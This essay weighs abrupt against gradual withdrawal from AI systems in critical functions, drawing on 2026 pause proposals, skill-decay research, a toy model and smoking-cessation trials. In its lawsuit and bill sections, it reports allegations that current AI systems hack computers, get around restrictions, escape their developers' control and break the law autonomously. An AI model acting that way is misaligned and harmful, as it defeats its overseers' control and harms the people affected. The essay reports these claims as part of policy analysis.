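# Gradual or Abrupt: How Organisations Should Withdraw from AI Systems in Critical Functions

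## What withdrawing from an AI system means

An organisation withdraws from an AI system when it stops using software that has come to do part of its work. Organisations can usually drop software without much trouble, but withdrawal is harder in critical functions, where an interruption quickly harms people or the organisation. Examples include diagnosis, payments, control of a power grid and the analysis of intelligence. The organisation can end all use in one step, which is abrupt withdrawal, or reduce it in planned steps until nothing is left, which is a taper.

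Stopping an AI system abruptly may leave some of its work undone, while withdrawing it gradually keeps in service a system that somebody has judged unsafe, unlawful or unfit. There is little direct evidence on how to choose between the two for AI. Much of the best evidence comparing abrupt and gradual stopping comes from medicine, where researchers have run trials with smokers, people on antidepressants and patients on ventilators.

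### What can force a stop

People talk about "stopping AI" when they mean events that have very different effects on a hospital or a bank.

| Event | Systems already in use | Usual notice | Is a taper possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training or release | Keep running | Irrelevant to users | No need for one |
| Recall or corrective order | Stop, or continue after a fix | Days to months, depending on the danger | Sometimes |
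| Retirement of a model by its provider | Stop on an announced date | Weeks to months, sometimes longer | Yes, until that date |
| Legal or political ban | Stop when the law, court or government requires it | From none to years | Only if the terms allow it |
| Outage | Stop, then come back | None | No |
| Emergency shutdown | Stop, perhaps for good | Minutes at best | No |

A pause on training or release applies to models that customers do not have yet. A bank that runs its fraud checks on last year's model can keep using it during the pause.

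A recall of a car or medical device often means repairing it while the owner keeps it, and a corrective order for an AI system could likewise end in an update or a narrower range of uses. Retirement is the most routine event in the table. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, sets a retirement date and usually names a successor, and most customers switch without anyone going back to doing the work by hand.

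Bans vary the most. A legislature can allow years for the change, while a court order may bind from the day the judge signs it. A government can also act against a single supplier, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

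In an outage or an emergency shutdown, the AI system is already off, so the organisation cannot withdraw gradually. It had to do any gradual work earlier, by preparing a fallback, which is a ready way of running the function without the system.

### The pause proposals of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, companies, plaintiffs and legislators proposed several kinds of halt. Most would stop development but leave deployed systems alone. One demand by Florida would clearly take a system away from its current users, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act probably would too, if its text means what it appears to mean. A lawsuit by four nonprofits is harder to classify.

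Anthropic's own pause is the clearest case of a halt that takes no system out of use. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which the developer fits it to an enormous body of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September that called for a slowdown. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,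 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay affects an unreleased generation of models and does not change the availability of current ones, so a hospital already using Claude did not have to withdraw from it because of the pause.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also paused some of its work. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking, among other things, an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models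 share human values. These measures concern future models, but Florida has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court agrees, a school that had built its lessons around ChatGPT would have to withdraw from a system it already uses, on the judge's timetable. Florida's motion on new models was still pending in mid-November.

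The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November, under California's law against unfair business practices. News accounts differ slightly on what the nonprofits want. Claims Journal, carrying a Reuters report, described an order barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. On either account, a hospital could keep using the model it already has.

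But the legal theory goes further than that request. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from a little-known news site, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two concern development, namely recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers or that can escape their developers' control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also describes today's leading systems as "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm". A judge who accepted all of this would have grounds to look at models now in service as well as new ones. That is a long way off, since by 13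 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which such systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

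The bill's details suggest that it would also cover AI systems already in use. Superintelligence under the bill includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). These traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' press release attributed both abilities to today's models. The Reason article is an opinion piece by an opponent of the bill, but its argument rests on the bill's wording and the sponsors'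 statements. It is hard to see how a ban on possession and deployment could exempt a model with a listed trait merely because a hospital already uses it.

The sponsors' summary lists no wind-down period for users of such a model. Under the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some customers might get back an altered model instead of losing theirs. The department would have superintelligence itself destroyed.

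Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats have since won Congress back, and Casar now wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. British legislators also have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

### The terms, in one hospital department

Suppose a radiology department receives 1,000 chest scans a week. An AI system reads 600 of them and drafts the reports, which a radiologist signs after a glance. Radiologists read the other 400 themselves. The department's reliance on the system, meaning the share of the work the system does, is 60 per cent.

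Unassisted capacity is the share of the work that people and simpler tools could do to standard without the system. Say it is 70 per cent, because the radiologists have some slack and could work longer hours. If the system stops on Monday, 300 of the 1,000 weekly scans will go unread, or tired people will read them badly. The shortfall is this work that neither the system nor people are doing to standard. High reliance alone does not produce a shortfall. A department with the same 60 per cent reliance would have none if its radiologists could still read all 1,000 scans.

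Dependence is harder to determine, because it involves a comparison with a history that never happened. A function depends on a system when it does worse without the system than it would have done had the organisation never adopted it. Suppose the department would have kept enough radiologists to read 950 scans a week if it had never bought the AI. Without the AI it now manages 700, so adopting and then losing the system has left it 250 scans a week worse off. The other 50 would have gone unread anyway. Nobody can observe the 950. The number of scans the department read each week in the year before it bought the system is an obvious substitute, but it misleads if the number of scans or the supply of radiologists has changed since.

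With these numbers, a taper could begin by cutting the system's share from 600 scans to 300, since the department's staff can handle 700. Moving the last 300 to staff takes time, for hiring or for practice. Meanwhile, some patients still get their readings from a system that the hospital has decided to give up. This continued use during the withdrawal is called exposure.

Relapse, the medical word for the return of a habit or an illness after stopping, here means an organisation's return to the withdrawn system. It can be open, as when a manager switches the AI back on during a bad week, or covert, as when a junior doctor uses an old login that still works. Doctors distinguish relapse from discontinuation symptoms, the temporary effects of stopping. In a radiology department, these would include slow, anxious reading in the first fortnight. If the hospital bought the AI to clear a backlog,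 and the backlog grows again because there were never enough radiologists, the original problem has come back. Weekly output might look the same in both cases for a while, but only the discontinuation symptoms pass with time.

Substitution means replacing the withdrawn system with another AI system instead of with human work. This may well be sensible if the fault lay in one product, but it leaves the department as dependent on AI as before. A ban on a whole class of systems would rule out substitution.

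### How to read the medical evidence

In an imaginary trial of 1,000 smokers who want to quit, researchers randomly assign 500 to stop at once and 500 to cut down first. This randomisation makes the groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody measured, such as determination. If the smokers had chosen for themselves, the most determined might have picked the abrupt method and made it look better than it is.

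Six months later, 100 people in the abrupt group (20 per cent) and 80 in the gradual group (16 per cent) are still not smoking. The risk ratio is the gradual group's proportion divided by the abrupt group's, or 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80. Researchers use the word "risk" even when the outcome is good, so readers have to check which outcome was counted and which group is in the numerator. Here a ratio of 0.80 favours abrupt stopping because the outcome is staying off cigarettes, but it would favour the gradual method if the outcome were relapse.

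Chance alone could produce some difference between two groups of 500, so researchers calculate a confidence interval, which gives a range of ratios compatible with the data. The 95 per cent interval here runs from 0.61 to 1.04. The method used to calculate it would capture the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 such trials. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so this trial does not establish whether the methods differ. It also does not show that they are equally good, because the data are compatible with the gradual method working a good deal worse.

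A non-inferiority trial tests only whether one method is not much worse than another. The researchers decide beforehand how much worse they would tolerate, and that amount is the margin. In the example, the gradual group did 4 percentage points worse, with an interval from 8.8 points worse to 0.8 points better. If the margin was 5 points, the trial has failed to show that gradual stopping is non-inferior, because a loss of more than 5 points remains plausible. It has not shown that gradual stopping is inferior either, since the interval includes zero. With a margin of 10 points, the same data would have shown non-inferiority. Researchers must therefore fix the margin before they see results, and it is worth asking whether a loss as large as the margin would be tolerable.

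When a trial would be unethical or too slow, researchers use health records instead. In those records, doctors and patients chose how to stop a drug, and their reasons may be related to the patient's risk. Suppose doctors stopped a drug abruptly for 1,000 patients, of whom 500 were already at high risk of an overdose, and tapered it for another 1,000, of whom 100 were. Suppose also that 20 per cent of high-risk patients and 2 per cent of the others overdose however they stop. The abrupt group will have 110 overdoses and the tapered group 38, a risk ratio of about 2.9, even though the speed of stopping made no difference. This distortion is called confounding. Researchers can adjust for the risks that the records contain, but not for what a doctor noticed and never wrote down.

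Comparisons between organisations that withdrew from an AI system are open to the same error, because a hospital that switches off the AI that reads its scans overnight has quite possibly found something alarming, while one that phases it out over a year probably has not.

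## How dependence forms and what sets the right speed of stopping

Medical trials can guide a hospital or a bank only if losing an AI system resembles stopping a drug in the ways that determine how quickly to stop. It does to some extent, because bodies and organisations both adapt to help and remain changed after it ends. But these changes reverse in different ways, so withdrawing help gradually may suit a patient without benefiting a fraud team.

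### Dependence in a body

When a person takes certain drugs for months or years, the nervous system adjusts to them. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, a systematic review, calls these adjustments physical dependence and treats withdrawal symptoms as their only clinical sign. If the drug leaves the body faster than the adjustments reverse, the nervous system remains adapted to its presence. Doctors taper a drug so that the dose falls slowly enough for the body to readjust.

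The steps of a taper need not be equal. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, have a hyperbolic relationship between dose and effect, according to *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction*. Removing a milligram therefore changes the effect more at low doses, so a cut from 2 milligrams to 1 makes a bigger difference than a cut from 10 to 9.

Reward is a separate mechanism. Taking a drug or following a habit can give pleasure or relieve discomfort, and either effect makes a person more likely to do it again. Cues become attached to the habit, so a smoker who always lights up with coffee starts to want a cigarette when the coffee arrives. Repeated reinforcement of this kind can turn casual use into compulsion, according to the summary of behavioural addiction research in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues,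 2026).

People can be physically dependent on a drug without being addicted to it. Addiction means continuing to use a drug despite the harm it does. Nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes dependent, but only about 8 per cent or fewer of patients on long-term opioid treatment for pain become addicted, according to *Drug dependence is not addiction—and it matters*. The others may still need to taper off a drug they took exactly as prescribed.

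### Dependence in an organisation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to people who monitor an automated industrial process and must take control when it fails. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the machine may be a beginner again when they have to take over. Something has usually gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

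Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A fraud analyst who suddenly has to work without AI would lack the same kind of up-to-date knowledge, such as which scams are circulating that week.

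The first people to supervise automated plants had usually run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later operators would lack those skills. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, use the newer term never-skilling for the failure to learn basic skills during training. This failure can stay hidden for a long time. A radiology department may seem able to manage without AI until the last people who trained before its arrival retire.

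In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how quickly unused skills fade. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss within a day and a loss of 1.40 standard deviations after a year or more. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss that large takes an average performer down to the level of the bottom 8 per cent. But about half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2 per cent, or roughly four results, came from gaps of more than a year, so the estimate for the longest gaps is weakly supported.

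A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and included more long gaps without practice. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months without practice, and half the speed after about 13 months. The analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, so its findings apply more to endoscopists than to intelligence analysts.

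Skill loss after workplace training in general follows a less regular pattern. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results from 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. Losses over gaps longer than a day ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. A manager therefore cannot work out how much skill staff have lost from the length of the gap alone. The sensible check is to have them do some of the work without the system and score the results.

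People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In an experiment published in 1906, the psychologist Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained over 11 days. Tatel recounts this and similar results from other early researchers who tested themselves. These studies were tiny, but they suggest that a team of lapsed experts will become competent sooner than a team that never learned the work.

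There is some direct evidence that people come to depend on AI. Riva and colleagues report that endoscopists who had begun using AI routinely found fewer growths without it than they had before, and that people in experiments did worse just after losing an AI assistant than people who never had one. Neither finding shows how a whole organisation copes with losing AI. Riva and colleagues distinguish what individuals can do alone, what an organisation can do through its shared knowledge and routines, and what people and AI can do together. Productivity figures measure only what people and AI do together, so they can keep rising while the organisation's ability to replace the AI declines.

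An organisation can become dependent on an AI system even if its staff keep their skills. A hospital that hands most of its chest scans to an AI system may cut a radiologist's post, abolish the second reading and promise patients their results the same afternoon. It may also build up years of settings, labelled images and report templates that work only with one provider's software. Practising scan reading won't reverse these changes. The hospital has to recruit, change its promises and move its data, and each takes a different length of time.

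| | Body | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes during use | The nervous system adjusts to the drug | Skills fade, staff leave, and managers rebuild workflows and software around the system |
| What reverses the change | Time at a lower dose, or none | Practice, hiring and new software |
| What draws people back | Craving, cues and relief from symptoms | Backlogs, deadlines and old logins that still work |
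| Who suffers from a bad exit | Mainly the patient | Often customers, patients or the public |

The right speed of stopping depends mostly on what reverses the changes that dependence caused. A body readjusts by itself as the dose of a drug falls, though this may take a long time. In an organisation, time helps only if staff use it to do the work themselves. If a bank spends six months reducing an AI system's share of the work but gives that work to a contractor, its own staff will be no better prepared at the end. If it spends the six months planning while the AI continues to do everything, its staff will probably be less prepared than when it started.

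### Who has already compared AI with medicine

Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, named the distress, grief or anxiety that people may feel when an AI mental health tool suddenly ends or gets worse. They compare it mostly to the end of psychotherapy, and also to the irritability and anxiety of people who stop gaming. A therapist and client normally plan their last sessions. In one study that Kelly and colleagues cite, clients who had agreed to stop felt prepared, while clients whose counsellor had ended therapy were disappointed and worried.

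They mainly recommend "scaffold then fade", in which the tool gives a lot of structured support at first, then gradually hands responsibility to the user. They also want a minimum notice period with repeated reminders. If there is no time for a taper, the provider should at least explain what is happening, let users download a summary and a coping plan, and point them to other help.

Kelly and colleagues' treatment of notice is useful well beyond mental health. A provider can plan a change for months and still surprise everyone who uses the product. The change can also leave the tool available but behaving very differently, which the paper calls "zombie AI". If nobody tells a hospital about a provider's careful taper, the hospital still experiences an abrupt withdrawal.

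The paper is a viewpoint, though, and reports no trial of its remedies. Kelly and colleagues treat withdrawal-like distress as a hypothesised risk. They also think that long-term access, or at least some continuing access, may be better than even the best-planned ending, which does not help an organisation that must comply with a ban.

*Generic AI or Nothing* reports a survey of 393 adults in Britain who had used an AI wellbeing application shortly before it left the UK market in January 2026. When asked about their main source of support since then, 27 per cent named general-purpose AI, 26 per cent said they had none, and only 13 per cent had moved to professional care. Sixty per cent said their access to support had got worse. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether their mental health suffered as a result. It does show that people who lose an AI tool do not necessarily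 turn to human helpers, who may be expensive or have no free appointments.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) apply the language of addiction to AI more broadly. They argue that developers and technical researchers have neglected two results of over-reliance, addiction and deskilling (the gradual loss of abilities that people no longer practise). In a keyword search of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of which concerned deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant work, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

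When planning a withdrawal, it helps to distinguish lost skills from compulsive chatbot use. People who have lost a skill need practice, so blocking the website would do little for them. People who cannot stop themselves using a chatbot need help resisting it, and a training course would do little to provide that.

### Is it fair to call this addiction?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object that researchers have started to treat ordinary use of a useful tool as an illness. They counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, and that the studies do not provide it. They fear needless treatment and excessive regulation.

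An accountant may open the same AI tool every morning, think about it often and get annoyed when it is down. The accountant may treat email the same way, and neither habit shows a loss of control.

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries on addictive chatbot use, in which people who said they had experienced it described conflict with the rest of their lives and failed attempts to stop. Some were caught up in role-play, some in simulated companionship and some in endless questions. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, they cannot say how common it is, but their evidence makes it hard to argue that nobody has the problem.

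Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found much confusion. Researchers had adapted questionnaires about social media and smartphones, and one study had used items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Most of the studies were one-time surveys, and more than half involved students. Dagnino and colleagues sort the field into compulsive use, emotional dependence, and over-reliance, in which people delegate too much of their thinking. They find converging signs that over-reliance erodes skills, including an experiment in which students did worse at problem-solving and coding once they no longer had AI.

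Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues seem right to reject the label of addiction for most use of AI at work. An organisation can depend on an AI system without any of its employees being addicted to it, just as a patient can depend on a prescribed medicine. A hospital that depends on such a system has a problem even if its radiologists dislike the software. After a withdrawal, they might go back to it because they have 200 unread scans on a Friday afternoon, rather than because they crave it.

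This affects how far the medical trials apply to organisations. Studies of quitting smoking are about people resisting something they want, which is rarely the main difficulty for a department. Weaning a patient from a ventilator seems a closer comparison, because the patient has to take back work that a machine was doing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An organisation can bring in capacity from outside, whereas a body has to recover with the parts it has. The organisation can hire a retired radiologist on Monday and have part of the missing capacity by the end of the week, buy another AI system, or send some of the work elsewhere.

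An organisation can rehearse working without an AI system before withdrawing it, whereas a patient cannot find out what life without a drug is like while still taking the full dose. A bank, for example, can have ten analysts check payments by hand while the AI checks the same payments in the background, and then compare the results. The organisation can also choose the order in which it gives up different uses. It might take the system off the decisions that worry the regulator on the first day and leave it sorting post for another month. A doctor who lowers a dose generally weakens all of the drug's effects together.

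The last difference is that a smoker who chooses a bad way of quitting bears most of the consequences, while a hospital's bad choice may hurt patients who never agreed to the AI system and had no say in its removal. This is true whether the hospital stops gradually or abruptly. Managers who bear none of the harm may prefer whatever is cheapest or least embarrassing for them.

### A simple model of the choice

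The following model uses invented numbers and does not come from a published study. It illustrates what an organisation would have to know before choosing how fast to withdraw.

Suppose an AI system has been doing all of a function's work. During the withdrawal it does a share *a*, and people can do a share *c* to standard, which leaves a shortfall of 1 − *a* − *c*. People improve by doing the work, so *c* grows at a rate of *r*(1 − *a*) per week until it reaches 1. A week in which the AI does all the work causes harm *h*, a week in which no work gets done causes harm *k*, and smaller shares cause proportionally less harm.

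Let *c* start at 0.4 and let *r* be 0.1 a week. If the organisation stops using the AI at once, *a* falls to zero and *c* reaches 1 after six weeks, when people can do everything. The shortfall falls in a straight line from 0.6 to zero, averaging 0.3. Over six weeks this comes to 1.8 week-equivalents, as much undone work as if the whole function had stopped for 1.8 weeks, so the cost is 1.8*k*.

Now suppose the organisation matches its taper to its capacity, cutting the AI's share to 0.6 on the first day and lowering it further only as people become able to take over. There is never a shortfall, but people at first practise on only 40 per cent of the work, so *c* initially grows by just 0.04 a week. Growth speeds up as they take on more, like compound interest: after *t* weeks, *c* = 0.4e^(0.1*t*). It reaches 1 after ln(2.5)/0.1, or about 9.2 weeks. Over that time the AI does 3.2 week-equivalents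 of work, which is the exposure, at a cost of 3.2*h*.

The taper is better only if 3.2*h* is less than 1.8*k*, which means a week of full AI use must do less than about 0.57 times the harm of a week with no work done.

| Share people can do at the start (*c*) | Stopping at once | Matched taper | Taper wins if *h*/*k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 weeks, shortfall 0.45 | 3.6 weeks, exposure 0.57 | 0.79 |
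| 0.4 | 6 weeks, shortfall 1.8 | 9.2 weeks, exposure 3.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 9 weeks, shortfall 4.05 | 23 weeks, exposure 14.0 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 10 weeks, shortfall 5.0 | Never starts | Does not apply |

In this model, the least prepared organisations gain the least from a gradual exit, although they might seem to need it most. When people can do only a tenth of the work, a matched taper gives them just that tenth to practise on, so the AI stays for 23 weeks. When they can do none of it, the AI keeps all the work, so they never learn to do it.

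Such an organisation could still taper if it accepted some shortfall. Suppose *c* is zero and people take on 10 per cent more of the work than they can yet do to standard. The AI is gone after 23 weeks, and people can do all the work a week later. The shortfall is about 2.4 week-equivalents instead of 5.0, but the exposure is 14.0, so tapering this way is worth doing only if the AI's work is fairly harmless.

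Doubling the learning rate *r* halves both the shortfall and the exposure, so better training reduces the losses from either exit but does not change the threshold that determines which one is preferable.

The harm from the AI is the hardest quantity here to estimate. If a regulator has withdrawn approval because the system misses slightly more tumours than it should, *h* may be a small fraction of *k*, since a scan that nobody reads reveals no tumours. If the system is leaking patients' records or giving attackers a way into the network, *h* could exceed *k*. If it does, the hospital should stop at once, because all the thresholds in the table are below 1.

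### What happens when the assumptions change

Stopping at once does well in the model partly because of the generous assumption that people who suddenly face all the work learn at the full rate, even from the part they do badly. Exhausted people may learn more slowly. Bainbridge thought that an operator taking over needed a lighter load than usual, but an abrupt withdrawal brings a heavier one.

Suppose that people learn only from the work they do to standard. After an abrupt stop, *c* then grows exactly as it does in the taper. With *c* at 0.4, recovery takes 9.2 weeks instead of six, and the shortfall is 3.2 instead of 1.8. The taper is better whenever *h* is less than *k*, for any starting value of *c* above zero. For an unprepared organisation with *c* at 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 1. The choice between a taper and an abrupt stop may therefore depend entirely on how quickly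 overloaded staff learn.

Large shortfalls can also do disproportionate harm. A clinic can deal with a few late scans by paying for overtime, but when most scans are late, the urgent ones get lost among the rest. Suppose harm grows with the square of the shortfall, while a 10 per cent shortfall remains as harmful as before. A 60 per cent shortfall is then six times as harmful as before. Stopping at once causes 7.2*k* of harm, and tapering is less harmful if *h*/*k* is below about 2.3.

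But the same curve can also favour stopping at once. If a complete stoppage remains as harmful as before and smaller gaps become less harmful, stopping at once does only 0.72*k* of harm and the threshold falls to 0.23. The organisation therefore needs to know how much harm a small gap does, as well as whether large gaps are disproportionately bad.

If small gaps do almost no harm, the taper can run slightly ahead of people's ability to take over the work. In the main example, leaving 10 per cent of the work undone until the AI is gone shortens the withdrawal from 9.2 weeks to 7.9 and cuts the exposure from 3.2 to 1.9.

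The speed of withdrawal matters less when a substitute is ready. Suppose another AI system can take over 40 per cent of the work on the first day, and people can do another 40 per cent. If the organisation stops using the old system at once, the shortfall starts at 20 per cent and totals only 0.33 week-equivalents. The exposure in a matched taper also falls, to 0.43. But if the new system has the same fault as the old one, the organisation will soon face another withdrawal, and its staff will be able to do little more of the work unassisted than before.

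Drills raise *c* before the organisation has to withdraw. Raising *c* from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the shortfall after an abrupt stop from 4.05 to 1.8, and the exposure in a matched taper from 14.0 to 3.2. With *r* at 0.1, working without the AI one day in five adds two percentage points a week to *c*, so this improvement would take 15 weeks if people forgot nothing between drills. The AI can check their work in the background on those days, as long as the organisation still trusts it enough for that.

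Bainbridge proposed something similar for industrial operators: a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice at plants where that was not feasible. She also saw that managers might neglect this practice because operators rarely need to step in when automation works well. For the same reason, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

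## Randomised trials of quitting smoking

Guidelines around the world generally recommend that smokers pick a day and stop completely, but many smokers cut down first. Researchers have compared the two methods in more than 20 randomised trials to see whether cutting down first makes people more likely to stop and less likely to relapse. An organisation that tapers off an AI system hopes for the same benefits, among others.

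### The English trial

Lindson-Hawley, Banting and colleagues (2016), in *Gradual versus abrupt smoking cessation*, recruited 697 smokers through 31 general practices in England. The participants were typically about 49 years old and smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Everyone agreed to quit on a set day two weeks later. The researchers randomly assigned 355 people to smoke as usual until that day and 342 to cut down daily, to half their usual number after one week and a quarter of it after two.

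People in the gradual group chose how to cut down. They could smoke only when a timer went off, with longer gaps each day, rank their cigarettes and drop their favourites or least favourites first, or keep a growing part of the day smoke-free.

The researchers tried to keep everything else equal. Nurses saw both groups on the same schedule, and both groups wore nicotine patches before quit day. During those two weeks, the gradual group also used a faster-acting nicotine product, such as gum, to replace the nicotine they no longer got from cigarettes. From quit day onwards, both groups used patches and a faster-acting product. People who said they had quit had to pass a breath test for carbon monoxide, a gas in cigarette smoke. The researchers counted anyone they lost contact with as a smoker.

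After four weeks, 39.2 per cent of the gradual group and 49.0 per cent of the abrupt group were abstinent. After six months, the figures were 15.5 and 22.0 per cent.

The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, with a margin set at a risk ratio of 0.81, so the researchers would have accepted gradual quitting if it was at most 19 per cent less successful than stopping at once. If half the abrupt group quit, the gradual group's quit rate could be up to 9.5 percentage points lower. To show non-inferiority, the 90 per cent confidence interval had to lie entirely above 0.81. The ratio at four weeks was 0.80, just below the margin, and the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.96.

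The trial also found evidence that the gradual method was worse. After the researchers adjusted for which nurse each person saw, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk of abstinence ran from 0.66 to 0.93. Cutting down first could therefore have made people 7 to 34 per cent less likely to be abstinent at four weeks.

Much of the gap in abstinence at four weeks arose before people had quit. Only 67 per cent of the gradual group came to the appointment on the day before quit day, against 83 per cent of the abrupt group. Then 61 per cent of the gradual group went at least 24 hours without smoking, against 71 per cent of the abrupt group. Among those people, 36 per cent of the gradual group and 31 per cent of the abrupt group had relapsed by four weeks, a difference that chance could explain. If as large a share of the gradual group had reached 24 hours as in the abrupt group,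 and its relapse rate had stayed the same, about 45 per cent of it would have been abstinent at four weeks, closing roughly three-fifths of the gap.

The similar relapse rates do not fully rule out that tapering contributed to relapse. People who got through two weeks of cutting down may have been more determined than people who only had to wait for quit day. If they were, they should have relapsed less, unless tapering made relapse more likely.

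The taper also reduced smoke intake less than the cigarette counts suggested. People who kept their diaries reported smoking 68 per cent fewer cigarettes by the end of the two weeks, close to the target of 75 per cent, but carbon monoxide in the group's breath had fallen by only 46 per cent. The two figures cover slightly different people, but some of them were probably drawing harder on their remaining cigarettes. Urges and withdrawal symptoms were similar in both groups over the four weeks after quit day, so cutting down first did not make stopping more comfortable.

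### People who preferred to taper

Before assigning anyone to a method, the researchers asked participants which one they preferred. Half preferred to cut down, a third preferred to stop at once and the rest did not mind.

| Preferred method | Abstinent at four weeks if assigned to cut down | Abstinent at four weeks if assigned to stop at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down (355 people) | 34.6% | 42.0% |
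| No preference (118) | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| Stopping at once (224) | 45.8% | 58.1% |

People who preferred to cut down did worse under either method. Overall, 38.3 per cent of them were abstinent at four weeks, compared with 52.2 per cent of those who preferred to stop at once. Those who preferred to cut down did no better when allowed to do so, with 34.6 per cent abstinent, compared with 42.0 per cent when told to stop at once. This difference could be chance, because each preference group was fairly small, but the abrupt method had a higher success rate by about the same proportion in all three groups.

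The most likely explanation is the one Lindson-Hawley and colleagues suggest, that less motivated smokers tend to choose the gradual method. A preference for tapering would then be a sign of weak commitment to quitting. This would also help to explain why, in surveys of people who quit without help, abrupt attempts succeed about twice as often as gradual ones, a larger gap than in the trial. Even among the 184 participants who had failed to quit and gave a view at four weeks, 112 said they would prefer to cut down gradually next time.

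A department that asks for a long taper off its AI system may likewise not have accepted that the system must be withdrawn. But it may also know that it lacks the staff to do the work without the system. That is a good reason for a taper, and smokers have no real equivalent. The request alone is therefore poor evidence that a taper will work, but managers can distinguish the two cases by measuring what staff can do unassisted.

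### What the pooled trials found

*Smoking reduction interventions for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Klemperer and colleagues, 2019) is a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. It pooled 22 trials with 9,219 participants, including the English one, and found no difference between cutting down first and stopping at once. In both groups, about 12 in every 100 people were abstinent after six months or more. The risk ratio was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.17. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in this result, because the interval is consistent with a small advantage for either method.

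Both results can be sound despite the difference between them. The English trial's interval at six months, 0.46 to 0.91, overlaps slightly with the pooled interval. If tapering makes people about 10 per cent less likely to quit, then by chance the English trial overestimated the harm and the pooled estimate underestimated it.

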